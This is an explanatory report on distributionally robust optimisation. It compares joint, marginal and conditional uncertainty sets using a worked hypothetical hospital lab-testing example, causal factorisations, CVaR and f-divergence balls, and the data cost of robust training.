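# Joint, marginal and conditional distributionally robust optimisation: which distributions may shift and what follows

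## Background: distribution shift and worst-case risk

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for making or judging a decision when the probability distribution of its consequences is not known exactly. It replaces the single distribution of ordinary statistics with a set of distributions, and scores each decision by its average loss under the worst distribution in that set. The idea is usually traced to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a seller who has to order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place DRO between stochastic programming and robust optimisation. Stochastic programming assumes one distribution and minimises the average loss under it. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome, which can make it too cautious to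 be useful. DRO averages the loss over outcomes, as stochastic programming does, but takes the worst case over distributions. In machine learning, the decision is the choice of a predictive model, and the uncertain distribution is that of the cases the model will be used on.

### Models, losses and a hospital

A predictive model is a function f that uses a case's observed covariates X to predict an outcome Y that cannot yet be observed. A loss function ℓ measures how bad each prediction is. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong prediction and 0 to a right one. The expected loss, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], is the average loss over the distribution P that generates the cases, and with this simple loss it equals the error rate. Because P is unknown, standard training picks the model with the lowest average loss on a sample from P, which is called empirical risk minimisation.

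A hypothetical hospital wants to predict whether a patient has a certain disease (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). Half of its patients are sick. Doctors order a laboratory test (O = 1) for 70% of the sick patients and 30% of the healthy ones. Among those tested, the result is positive for 80% of the sick patients and 20% of the healthy ones. The model's inputs are whether the patient was tested and, if so, the result. It predicts "sick" only after a positive test. The fraction of patients who are sick, tested and positive is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28, and similar products give the fractions for the other combinations of disease, testing and result.

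| | Tested, positive | Tested, negative | Not tested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick (Y = 1) | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Healthy (Y = 0) | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The model misclassifies sick patients with a negative test, sick patients without a test and healthy patients with a positive test, so its error rate is 0.07 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.25. No other rule with the same information has a lower error rate in this hospital, because in every column the model predicts the label with the larger probability mass.

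The hospital was invented for this report, with numbers simple enough to check by hand. It is based on a laboratory-testing example from *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021), which *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) turned into a small simulation. The simulation's numbers are close to those in the table. Half the patients are sick, doctors test about 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, and the model is right 75% of the time. However, the simulation's laboratory test returns a continuous value, while the hospital's test results are only positive or negative.

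### Why deployment data differ from training data

Suppose the laboratory runs short of supplies and the doctors now test only 50% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The prevalence of the disease, the accuracy of the test and the model itself are unchanged. But the model now misses the 0.25 of all patients who are sick and untested and the 0.05 who are sick with a negative test, and it raises a false alarm for 0.01. Its error rate rises from 0.25 to 0.31.

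A careful check before the shortage would not have revealed this. Subbaswamy and colleagues start from the observation that cross-validation and the bootstrap, the usual tools for estimating how a model will do on new cases, assume that those cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Data from other hospitals would help, but they are expensive, and those hospitals may not differ in the way that matters. Other data would be unethical to collect. The paper's example is a set of loan applications for which the researcher would have to force customers to change their spending.

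A change of policy is only one cause of such a shift. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) mention unmodelled effects of time, unobserved variables that affect the outcome, and differences between groups within a population. Speech recognition, for instance, works badly for speakers with minority accents. They also cite work in which models lost accuracy on new test data that researchers had built by the same procedure as the old. Even before any shift, an average can hide a group's high error rate. A group with 5% of a hospital's patients could have an error rate of 60% while the overall rate was 25%, if the rate for the remaining patients was about 23%. If that group then grows, or a clinic that mostly serves it adopts the model, the overall error rate moves towards 60%.

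*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes distribution shift from two other reasons why a model may perform poorly. Overfitting means that the sample was too small to represent P, even though deployment data do come from P. Contamination means that the sample itself contains errors or outliers. DRO addresses overfitting and distribution shift, which both harm performance after a model has been chosen. Contamination happens before that choice and belongs to the older field of robust statistics. Methods in that field search for a favourable clean distribution behind the contaminated data, which is nearly the reverse of DRO's search for an unfavourable future one.

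An analyst who worries only about overfitting can shrink the set as the sample grows. Duchi and Namkoong keep its size fixed because they are concerned with a shift, and collecting more records from before the shortage won't show what the doctors will do during it.

### Uncertainty sets and worst-case risk

The uncertainty set is the set of distributions over which one takes the worst expected loss. (Operations researchers often say "ambiguity set" for the same thing.) Write it 𝒬. The worst-case risk of a fixed model f is then

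$$R(f) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

where the supremum is simply the maximum whenever some distribution in the set attains it.

For example, the set could contain three distributions, one each for the hospital's present testing policy, the shortage, and a generous policy under which doctors test 90% of the sick and 50% of the healthy. Under the generous policy, 5% of all patients are sick people the model misses because they were not tested, 9% are sick people it misses after a negative result, and 5% are false alarms, so the error rate is 0.19. The expected losses under the three distributions are 0.25, 0.31 and 0.19 respectively, and the worst-case risk is the largest of these, 0.31.

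If the distribution in deployment belongs to the set, the expected loss cannot exceed 0.31. This bound need not hold for distributions outside the set. If the hospital stopped testing altogether, for example, the model would miss every sick patient and its error rate would be 0.50. Adding distributions to the set can only raise the worst-case risk or leave it unchanged. A very wide set therefore gives a broader guarantee, but its worst-case risk can be too high to help anyone make a decision. Thams and colleagues warn about the opposite mistake, in which the set leaves out an important real change and a low worst-case risk gives false confidence.

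Averaging over the set, instead of taking its worst member, requires a probability for each testing policy, and analysts usually use a set because they lack those probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues add a psychological argument for the worst-case criterion. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on an urn whose mixture they do not know, and many empirical studies have found the same aversion to unknown odds in insurance, finance and elsewhere. This aversion explains why the criterion appeals to people, but it is a weaker reason for a hospital to adopt it, since the worst member of a carelessly drawn set may be a testing policy that no hospital would ever use.

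### Evaluating a fixed model and training a new one

The same definition serves two different tasks. Evaluation takes a model as given and computes R(f). Training searches over models for the one with the smallest worst-case risk:

$$\min_{f} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X), Y)].$$

Both include an inner search for the worst distribution, which Kuhn and colleagues call "nature's subproblem", but only training uses the result to adjust the model.

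Subbaswamy and colleagues write for evaluators, such as an outside reviewer who receives a finished product and a test dataset. The reviewer wants to calculate the worst-case risk and identify the patients or conditions that produce it. A description of those patients or conditions can guide further development or go into a warning label. Thams and colleagues also address evaluation, and note that their method needs only the model's loss on each case, not access to the model itself.

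Training against the worst of the three testing policies would produce a model that ignores the laboratory result. It would predict "sick" whenever a doctor has ordered a test, whatever the result. This rule errs on sick patients without a test and healthy patients with one, so its risk is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 under the present policy, 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 in the shortage, and 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 under the generous policy. Its worst-case risk is therefore 0.30, compared with 0.31 for the original model, and no other rule that assigns one fixed prediction to each column of the table has a lower worst-case risk. Compared with the original model, the rule's risk is one percentage point lower in the shortage, but five points higher under the present policy and eleven points higher under the generous one.

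Few hospitals would accept that trade-off. The example is deliberately harsh, though, and in Duchi and Namkoong's experiments robust training often improved results on difficult cases while making the average moderately worse. They also state that the method is not guaranteed to beat ordinary training under shifts other than the worst one. An evaluator doesn't face this trade-off, because learning that the worst-case risk is 0.31 doesn't make the model worse for present patients. The remedy could still be a new model, a second test or a rule against using the model during shortages.

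### Subpopulations and conditional value at risk

Listing policies one by one works only when the analyst can think of them. A more general way to build an uncertainty set starts from the data and asks how badly the model does on some part of them, with a lower limit on how small the part may be. Formally, a distribution Q is a subpopulation of P with share at least s if one can write

$$P = \beta Q + (1-\beta) Q' \quad \text{for some } \beta \ge s,$$

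where Q′ is the distribution of everybody else. The subpopulation share s is thus the smallest fraction of the data that the worst case may consist of. Because βQ can nowhere exceed P, no event is more than 1/s times as probable under Q as under P. With s = 0.2, the worst case may make any type of patient up to five times as common as in the data. A smaller s means a larger set. Notation varies between papers: the letter s stands here for what Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, write as α₀ and Subbaswamy and colleagues as 1 − α.

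Such a set is useful because nobody has to name the groups in it. Duchi and colleagues give the example of US lenders, who are legally barred from asking applicants about race except to show compliance with anti-discrimination rules. Without that information, a lender cannot compute its model's error for each racial group. But a bound that holds for every subpopulation of share s covers any group that makes up at least a fraction s of the applicants.

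The highest expected loss over all these subpopulations is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance. It is the average of the worst fraction s of the losses. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) defined it for portfolios as the mean loss beyond a chosen quantile and showed how to compute it by minimising over a single threshold. For simplicity, they assumed that losses are continuously distributed. Losses that are either 0 or 1 violate this assumption, so the definition needs a small adjustment when many losses tie at the quantile.

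A small calculation from Oliveira (2026), in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, shows where the care goes. A loss is 0 with probability 0.80, 10 with probability 0.15 and 50 with probability 0.05. To find the CVaR for s = 0.10, fill up the worst tenth from the top. The losses of 50 supply 0.05 of the required 0.10. The other 0.05 has to come from the losses of 10, which have a mass of 0.15, so only a third of them enter:

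(0.05 × 50 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.10 = 30.

Averaging all losses of 10 or more would give 20, which is correct for the worst fifth but too low for the worst tenth. The subpopulation view also gives 30. With s = 0.10, the worst-case reweighting can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most ten. It therefore raises the probability of a loss of 50 from 5% to 50% and assigns the remaining 50% to losses of 10, which gives 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30. At s = 1, no reweighting is possible, so the CVaR is the ordinary mean, 4. It reaches its maximum of 50 when s is 0.05 or below.

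In training, s therefore controls the balance between the average case and the extreme one. Duchi and Namkoong prove this for estimating a single number from a mixture of populations under squared loss. Suppose nine tenths of the observations scatter around 0 and one tenth around 10, with the same bell-shaped noise. At s = 1, the best estimate is the overall mean, 1, whose squared distance is 1 from the larger population's centre and 81 from the smaller one's. As s approaches zero, the best estimate moves to the midpoint, 5, which has a squared distance of 25 from both centres. The procedure finds the midpoint without data on which population each observation belongs to, but the average squared distance rises from 9 to 25.

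The distributions in a set of this kind can only make existing cases rarer or more common. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that one cannot use data from an emergency department to assess how a model will perform in an intensive care unit, where some events happen that never occur in an emergency department.

### Joint, marginal and conditional DRO

The share s limits how far the distribution may shift in the worst case, but it does not determine which features may shift. The three main formulations of DRO differ in which features they allow to shift.

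- Joint DRO lets the whole distribution P(X, Y) change, including the relation between covariates and outcome.
- Marginal DRO lets only a marginal distribution change, usually P(X), and holds fixed the conditional distribution of everything else given it.
- Conditional DRO lets one conditional distribution P(W | Z) change, for example how often doctors order a test (W) given a patient's condition (Z), while P(Z) and the distribution P(V | W, Z) of the remaining variables V stay fixed.

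The hospital's shortage fits the conditional formulation because half of all patients are still sick and the test is as accurate as before. P(Y | X) does change, however, because a larger share of the untested patients are now sick.

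## Deciding which parts of the distribution may change

A common kind of uncertainty set contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a distance limits the size of a shift without modelling how the shift arises. A set wide enough to include the hospital's shortage may also include hospitals where the test has become less accurate for no reason, while a narrower set may leave the shortage out. An analyst can avoid this by deciding first which parts of the distribution may change, and then by how much. The decision takes five steps.

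1. List the variables and what generates each of them.
2. Write the joint distribution as a product of factors that follows this process.
3. Mark the factor that may change.
4. Ask of each remaining factor whether it would survive that change.
5. Check that the records include the necessary variables and the kinds of case that the change would make common.

### The factors of the hospital's distribution

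The hospital's records hold three variables: the disease Y, the test order O and the result L, which stays blank for patients without a test. O and L together make up the model's covariates X. The disease comes first. It causes symptoms, the symptoms lead doctors to order tests for some patients, and the result depends on the disease and on the accuracy of the test. In this order, the joint distribution is

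$$P(Y, O, L) = P(L \mid O, Y)\, P(O \mid Y)\, P(Y).$$

Each entry in the hospital's table is a product of these three factors.

Subbaswamy and colleagues write the general form as

$$P(V \mid W, Z)\, P(W \mid Z)\, P(Z).$$

As in the definition of conditional DRO, a shift replaces P(W | Z) with another conditional Q(W | Z) and keeps the other two factors fixed. For a change in testing policy, Z is the disease Y, W is the test order O and V is the result L. The disease can belong to Z even though it isn't an input to the model, because the evaluator's records include the eventual diagnosis. The frequency of a result can still change when its factor is fixed. When doctors order fewer tests, fewer patients have a positive result, although P(L | O, Y) stays the same.

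One can split any joint distribution into such factors, in any order, so writing the product requires no assumption. The assumption is that two of the factors stay the same when the third changes. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, use selection diagrams, which can make this assumption explicit. These are causal graphs, with arrows from causes to effects, plus a node for the environment that has an arrow into each variable whose mechanism may differ between training and deployment. In the hospital's diagram, this node points only at O. The missing arrow into L amounts to a claim that the laboratory will keep working as it does now, which its staff can confirm or dispute without knowing any statistics.

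### Joint, marginal and conditional sets as choices of Z and W

The same factorisation covers all three formulations. If Z is empty and W contains all the variables, the result is joint DRO. If Z is empty and W is X, it is marginal DRO. If Z is non-empty, it is conditional DRO.

W can also be a small part of X. Duchi and colleagues mention computer-vision datasets whose images come mostly from western Europe and the United States. A developer who wants good performance in other regions can let W be the location alone. The rest of the image and its label then belong to V, and their distribution within each location is assumed to stay the same. Singh and colleagues show that a bounded intervention on the shifting variable gives exactly the marginal set if that variable has no causes among the other variables and the data have no unmeasured confounders (hidden common causes of two variables).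 Their example is the age of diabetic patients, which may differ between a large city hospital and a small rural one.

| Formulation | May change | Stays fixed | Assumption | Reasonable when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint: Z empty, W = (X, Y) | $P(X, Y)$ | Nothing | A limit on the size of the shift is enough to exclude implausible distributions | Nobody knows what will change, or many things may change together | The worst case is a population that no real process would produce |
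| Marginal, covariates: Z empty, W = X | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Cases with the same X have the same chance of each outcome everywhere | Annotators label from X alone | Unmeasured causes of Y differ between groups, or X includes a decision that depends on Y |
| Marginal, classes: Z empty, W = Y | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | Sick patients have the same distribution of X everywhere, and so do healthy ones | A disease spreads while its symptoms and the testing policy stay the same | Doctors change whom they test |
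| Conditional, policy: Z = Y, W = O | $P(O \mid Y)$ | $P(Y)$ and $P(L \mid O, Y)$ | The new policy affects neither who is sick nor how accurate the test is | Doctors change whom they test, with the same patients and the same laboratory | Doctors also change how they test, or an omitted variable influences both the order and the result |
| Conditional, outcome: Z = X, W = Y | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X)$ | The mix of covariates stays the same | An unmeasured cause of Y changes | The covariates change as well |

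For the same share s, the joint set contains all the others. If a shift makes each value of W at most 1/s times as probable given Z and leaves the other factors fixed, it also makes each complete record at most 1/s times as probable. The worst-case risk under joint DRO is therefore never lower than under the other formulations, and an analyst who has no idea what might change can reasonably start with joint DRO.

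But the choice also determines which worst case the analyst sees. Subbaswamy and colleagues evaluated a real diagnostic model with s = 0.6. When they let the distribution of the covariates change, the worst case had a substantially different age distribution from the data. When they let only the ordering of tests change, the age distribution stayed the same. A reviewer who asked about testing but received the first result would have learned about a different group of patients. Testing can vary largely independently of the patient population. The same researchers had data from two hospitals with similar demographics and sepsis prevalence, where doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at one and 23% at the other.

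### When P(Y | X) stays the same

Marginal DRO over the covariates assumes that P(Y | X) stays fixed. Duchi and colleagues consider this appropriate when human annotators produce the label from X. An annotator who labels a photograph from its contents alone will give it the same label whether such photographs make up 1% or 30% of the collection. The argument requires that annotators use only X and that their instructions stay the same. The first condition fails if radiologists consult a patient's notes while labelling an X-ray image and the model sees only the image, because their labels then reflect information that X lacks.

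Most outcomes in medicine or criminal justice don't come from annotators, but P(Y | X) can still shift when variables missing from the data differ between groups. In the example that Duchi and colleagues give, X is the type of crime, Y is whether the person offends again, and the groups are racial groups. Income and location affect re-offending and differ between the groups, but the data do not record them. Suppose that, among people with the same type of offence, 20% of those with a stable income offend again, compared with 60% of those without one. The overall rate for this offence is 30% in a population where three quarters have a stable income, and 50% where only one quarter do. P(Y | X) therefore differs by 20 percentage points between the two populations, even though X and the effect of income are the same in both. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) names noncompliance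 as another possible cause of such outcome shifts, which could occur, for example, when the records list a drug that some patients never take.

If the records included income, adding it to X would make the assumption hold, because a change in how many people have a stable income would then be a change in P(X). Without income data, the analyst has to let P(Y | X) vary within some limit, as Duchi and colleagues do in an extension of their method.

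### A change in testing changes P(Y | X) and P(X | Y)

In the hospital, the assumption fails instead because X includes a doctor's decision, which depends on Y. No unmeasured cause of the disease has changed.

Suppose doctors become more reluctant to test anyone. Thams and colleagues describe such a change as a shift in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and lowering the log-odds by 1 divides the odds by e, about 2.72. Before the shift, the odds that a sick patient gets a test are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. Dividing by 2.72 gives 0.858, which corresponds to a probability of 0.858/1.858 = 46.2%. For healthy patients the odds fall from 0.429 to 0.158, so doctors test 13.6% of them.

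Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a patient without a test is sick. Of all patients, 0.5 × 0.538 = 0.269 are sick and untested, and 0.5 × 0.864 = 0.432 are healthy and untested, so

$$P(\text{sick} \mid \text{untested}) = \frac{0.269}{0.269 + 0.432} = 0.38.$$

Before the change it was 0.15/0.50 = 0.30. No patient has become sicker, but going untested is weaker evidence of health than when doctors tested most of the sick.

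| Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Positive result, for a sick patient with a test | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Test, for a sick patient | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Test, for a healthy patient | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Sick, for a patient without a test | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Sick, for a patient with a negative test | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Sick, for a patient with a positive test | 0.90 | 0.93 |

All three values of P(Y | X), in the last three rows, have changed. No marginal set over X can contain the new distribution, however large the set is, because Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting cases by any function of X alone leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. Suppose a reviewer knows that 70.1% of patients will go without a test, 19.8% will test positive and 10.1% will test negative, and reweights the old records to match. The share of sick patients in the reweighted records is 0.701 × 0.30 + 0.198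 × 0.90 + 0.101 × 0.37 = 43%. The true share is higher, because a shortage of laboratory supplies doesn't change how many patients are sick. The reviewer would also expect an error rate of 0.27, when the true rate is 0.33.

Holding the class conditionals P(X | Y) fixed, which assumes that only the prevalence of the disease may change, also fails. The test order is part of X, and the probability that a sick patient has no test has risen from 0.30 to 0.54. No change in prevalence can reproduce the new data, because even a hospital with no sick patients would leave 70.0% of its patients untested under the old policy, slightly below the 70.1% under the new one.

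Real patient records contain many tests, which doctors order at different times. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) distinguish the covariates that could be observed in a patient from those that doctors actually observed. A "clinical presence shift" is a change in what doctors record and when. The distribution of the observable covariates stays the same, as does the distribution of the outcome given those covariates and the pattern of observation. The shift changes both the distribution of the observed covariates and the distribution of the outcome given them. These changes are usually called a covariate shift and an outcome shift, although here they have a single cause.

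### Whether the other factors survive

The fourth step is easy to pass in theory, but a real shortage shows what can go wrong. In June 2024 a manufacturer's supply of blood-culture bottles, which laboratories use to detect bacteria in the blood (bacteraemia), ran short. *Blood culture bottle shortage mitigation efforts* (Doern, Whitman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Virginia Commonwealth University's health system asked its doctors to order fewer cultures. Orders fell from 140 to 90 a day. The share of positive cultures rose from 8.8% to 12.1%, and in the main emergency department from 10.2% to 19.5%. The projected number of patients diagnosed with bacteraemia for the whole of July was 125, compared with an average of 136.5 in the two previous Julys.

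These figures broadly fit a change in P(O | Y) with the same patients, in which doctors mostly dropped cultures that would have been negative. They don't prove it, since nobody can count the infections in patients who had no culture. But P(L | O, Y) changed as well. Doctors normally take two sets of bottles per patient, because one set can miss an infection. During the shortage, 36% of patients had only one set, compared with 17% in earlier summers. Of 760 patients with bacteraemia, 256 had tested positive in only one of their two sets. Doern and colleagues assume that a single set would have missed half of these, or 17% of all infections. An uncertainty set that held the accuracy of the test fixed would have excluded this change. It would be better to give W three values, for no culture, one set and two sets, because the accuracy of a given number of sets need not change when doctors take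 fewer of them.

Doctors who test less don't always become more selective. At a children's hospital, restrictions during a bottle shortage reduced blood cultures by 24.1% in the emergency department and 45.8% among inpatients, and *Rapid Diagnostic Stewardship and Blood Culture Use in a Pediatric Medical Center* reports no statistically significant rise in the share of positive results. A steady share doesn't show that P(Y | X) is fixed. If the doctors in the hypothetical hospital halved their testing of both groups, to 35% of the sick and 15% of the healthy, 70% of the patients with a test would be sick, as before, but the share of the sick among patients without a test would rise from 30% to 0.325/0.75 = 43%.

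Sometimes the patient population and the testing policy change together. Jeanselme and colleagues compare intensive-care patients admitted to the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Centre on weekdays with those admitted at weekends. Among patients with favourable outcomes, doctors ordered fewer distinct tests at weekends than for similar patients on weekdays. Weekend patients also have worse outcomes on average, so an analyst who let only the testing change would capture just part of the difference between weekdays and weekends.

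### When a new conditional is a new policy

One can compute a worst case for any factorisation, including one that corresponds to nothing a hospital could do. Thams and colleagues give an example in which the records also contain the patient's age A. An analyst might write

$$P(Y)\, P(O \mid Y)\, P(L, A \mid O, Y)$$

and let only P(O | Y) change. The product is a correct description of the present data. But age now comes after the test order, and holding the last factor fixed means holding fixed the ages of the patients with a test and the ages of those without one.

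Suppose that 50 of 100 sick patients are old and 50 are young, and that doctors test 45 of the old and 25 of the young. Old patients then make up 64% of those tested (45 of 70) and 17% of those not tested (5 of 30). If testing falls from 70 to 50 patients while these two percentages stay fixed, there will be about 32 old patients among the 50 tested and about 8 among the 50 not tested. That makes about 40 old patients instead of 50, although a fall in testing cannot change anyone's age.

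A causal factorisation puts each variable after its causes:

$$P(A, Y)\, P(O \mid A, Y)\, P(L \mid O, A, Y).$$

Here Z contains both age and disease, and there are still 50 old and 50 young patients however the doctors change the middle factor. Including age in Z can also keep the last factor stable. Suppose the test detects the disease in 90% of old patients and 62% of young ones. Under the present policy it detects 0.9 × 45 + 0.62 × 25 = 56 of the 70 sick patients who are tested, the same 80% as before. If the doctors responded to the shortage by testing all the old patients and none of the young, it would detect 90%. An analyst who had left age out would see P(L | O, Y) change, although the laboratory worked as before.

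The general condition comes from Subbaswamy and colleagues, who assume a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and random noise. A new policy replaces the function for W and leaves the others unchanged. If the data have no unmeasured confounders, and Z contains every variable that is not a direct or indirect effect of W, then any change in P(W | Z) corresponds to such a replacement. Informally, Z has to include the variables that influence both W and what comes after it. The paper also covers unmeasured confounders, which change what Z must contain.

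Thams and colleagues show that Z can include any variable, even one that doctors have so far ignored, as long as adding it creates no cycle in the causal graph. An analyst can therefore study a hospital that starts to ration tests by age, even if only the disease has influenced test orders until now. Z cannot include the test result, because the result depends on whether the test is ordered.

Causal knowledge can restrict a set further. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, use the functions relating the variables as well as the graph, so that the set contains more realistic distributions. This requires more knowledge than a list of causes, and many hospitals would struggle to draw even the graph with confidence. Thams and colleagues accept that an analyst may have to use a non-causal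 factorisation when the causal structure is unknown. The worst-case risk is still valid for that set, but the analyst shouldn't present it as the result of a change in testing.

### What the records must contain

A set can only involve recorded variables. In the hospital example, the critical variable is Y for untested patients. Knowing that doctors test 70% of the sick requires knowing how many sick patients they didn't test, and a hospital that diagnoses the disease only through the test can't know that. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. It arises in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which uses eICU, a collection of intensive-care records from many hospitals. Outcomes there such as hypoxaemia (low oxygen in the blood) are known only if a clinician ordered the relevant test within a fixed number of hours. Later diagnoses can sometimes supply the missing outcomes.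 Otherwise the hospital could test a random sample of the patients its doctors would not have tested.

The records must also contain the cases that would become common. All the sets in the table above work by reweighting. After the drop in testing, for example, each sick patient without a test counts 0.538/0.30 = 1.79 times as much as before, and each sick patient with a test counts 0.462/0.70 = 0.66 times as much. As with subpopulations, no weight can create a case that the data lack. If the hospital never tests children, their odds of a test are zero and remain zero when multiplied by any factor. Thams and colleagues prove that every shifted distribution in their own sets has the same support as the original, meaning that exactly the same cases are possible. A plan to start testing children therefore lies outside every set that could be built from these records.

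Uncertainty sets based on Wasserstein distances avoid this limit and can include cases that are absent from the data. These distances measure how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that these sets are hard to compute and often require restrictions on the loss function. The sets also replace missing observations with an assumption about which cases are similar, but a test may well behave differently in children than in the adults with the most similar records. A few observations help only a little. If doctors tested five children last year, an estimate of the model's performance in a hospital that routinely tests children would rest on those five records.

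## Protecting against any change in the joint distribution

Joint DRO lets every part of P(X, Y) change and limits only the size of the change. An analyst therefore needs a way to measure that size, and a common choice is an f-divergence. Let L be the likelihood ratio dQ/dP, the factor by which a new distribution Q multiplies the probability of each case under the old distribution P. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is

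$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P[f(L)],$$

and the uncertainty set is the ball of all Q with a divergence of at most ρ. Blanchet and colleagues describe such a ball as all the ways of reweighting the sample within a budget. The function f sets the price of each weight. For example, f(t) = (t − 1)²/2 gives the χ²-divergence and f(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

In the hospital's shortage, doctors test 50% of the sick instead of 70%, and 10% of the healthy instead of 30%. Sick patients without a test get a weight of 0.5/0.3 = 5/3, sick patients with a test 5/7, healthy patients without a test 9/7, and healthy patients with a test 1/3. These weights differ from 1 by 2/3 for 30% of the patients and by 2/7 for the other 70%, so the χ²-divergence is

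½ × [0.30 × (2/3)² + 0.70 × (2/7)²] = 0.095.

A χ²-ball has to have at least this radius to include the shortage.

### Subpopulations as a ball

The set of all subpopulations with share s is also a ball. Its divergence is D∞(Q‖P), the logarithm of the largest weight L (ignoring events of probability zero), and its radius is log(1/s). As noted earlier, no case in a subpopulation of share s has a weight above 1/s. Conversely, suppose no weight exceeds 1/s, for some s below 1. Then P − sQ is nowhere negative and has total mass 1 − s. Dividing it by 1 − s gives a distribution Q′ with P = sQ + (1 − s)Q′, so Q is a subpopulation of share s. The largest weight in the shortage is 5/3, so the shortage belongs to the set if s is 0.6 or less.

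Duchi and Namkoong treat both kinds of ball as members of one family, in which f(t) grows like tᵏ for large weights. The χ²-divergence has k = 2, and the subpopulation set is the limit as k goes to infinity. For a given ρ, a smaller k penalises large weights less, so the ball is larger. The worst-case risk over any f-divergence ball is the highest risk given by any mixture, from a certain set, of CVaRs with different values of s. Most of what follows therefore uses the CVaR, which is easier to calculate.

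### The dual and how training uses it

Searching over all distributions in the set would be hopeless for a large dataset, but a short argument reduces the search to a single number. Write ℓ for the loss and (a)₊ for the larger of a and 0. Because the weights average to 1, any threshold η satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L\ell] = \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[L(\ell-\eta)] \le \eta + \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+].$$

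The inequality holds because L is at most 1/s where the loss exceeds η, and at least zero where it doesn't. Every η therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The bound is exact if η is the loss that separates the worst fraction s from the rest. One can then set L to 1/s above η and to 0 below it, and give cases with a loss of exactly η whatever weight makes the average 1. The result is

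$$\sup_{Q} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+] + \eta\right\}.$$

For the earlier example with losses of 0, 10 and 50 and s = 0.10, the best threshold is η = 10. The formula gives 0.05 × 40/0.10 + 10 = 30, as before.

Training minimises the expression in braces over the model's parameters and η together. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the whole problem is convex. At each step, cases with a loss below η contribute nothing to the gradient, and cases with a loss above η are weighted by 1/s. The slope in η is 1 − P(ℓ > η)/s, so η rises as long as more than a fraction s of the cases have losses above it.

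Large models train on small random batches, and the worst part of a batch has, on average, a lower loss than the worst part of the data. Suppose that s = 0.5 and each batch contains two of the hospital's patients. The worst half of a batch is then one patient, who is misclassified if the model gets at least one of the two wrong. The probability of this is 1 − 0.75² = 0.44, while the true worst-case risk, as shown below, is 0.50. With ten patients per batch, the average error rate in the worst half is 0.495. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) bound this bias in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. For convex losses, their algorithms need a number of gradient evaluations that doesn't depend on the size of the training set. In experiments on image data, they were 9 to 36 times more efficient than methods that use all the data at every step.

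### What robustness costs in data

The worst-case risk depends mainly on rare, costly cases, and a sample contains few of them. Duchi and Namkoong work out the price for bounded losses and for any finite k above 1. With n training cases, the worst-case risk of the trained model exceeds the lowest achievable one by an amount of order

$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For k = 2 and above, this is the usual rate of n^(−1/2), at which halving the excess takes four times as much data. For k = 1.5 it takes eight times as much, and for k = 1.25 it takes 32 times as much. They also prove that no other procedure can have a better rate in n, again up to logarithmic factors.

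These rates are for the least favourable distribution. For one fixed distribution and a sufficiently smooth problem, the estimated parameters converge at the usual rate, and an analyst can calculate ordinary confidence intervals. The theorems do not cover the CVaR itself, where k is infinite, but it is also difficult to estimate because few records contribute. With 1,000 records and s = 0.05, the estimate of the worst-case risk uses only the 50 records with the highest losses.

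The extra data sometimes bring no benefit. If the true relation is linear and the noise has a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the true coefficients make large losses less likely than any other coefficients do. They therefore minimise both the average loss and the worst-case risk for every f-divergence. Robust training then has the same target as ordinary training and may estimate it less precisely. Robust training can help when no single model fits everyone.

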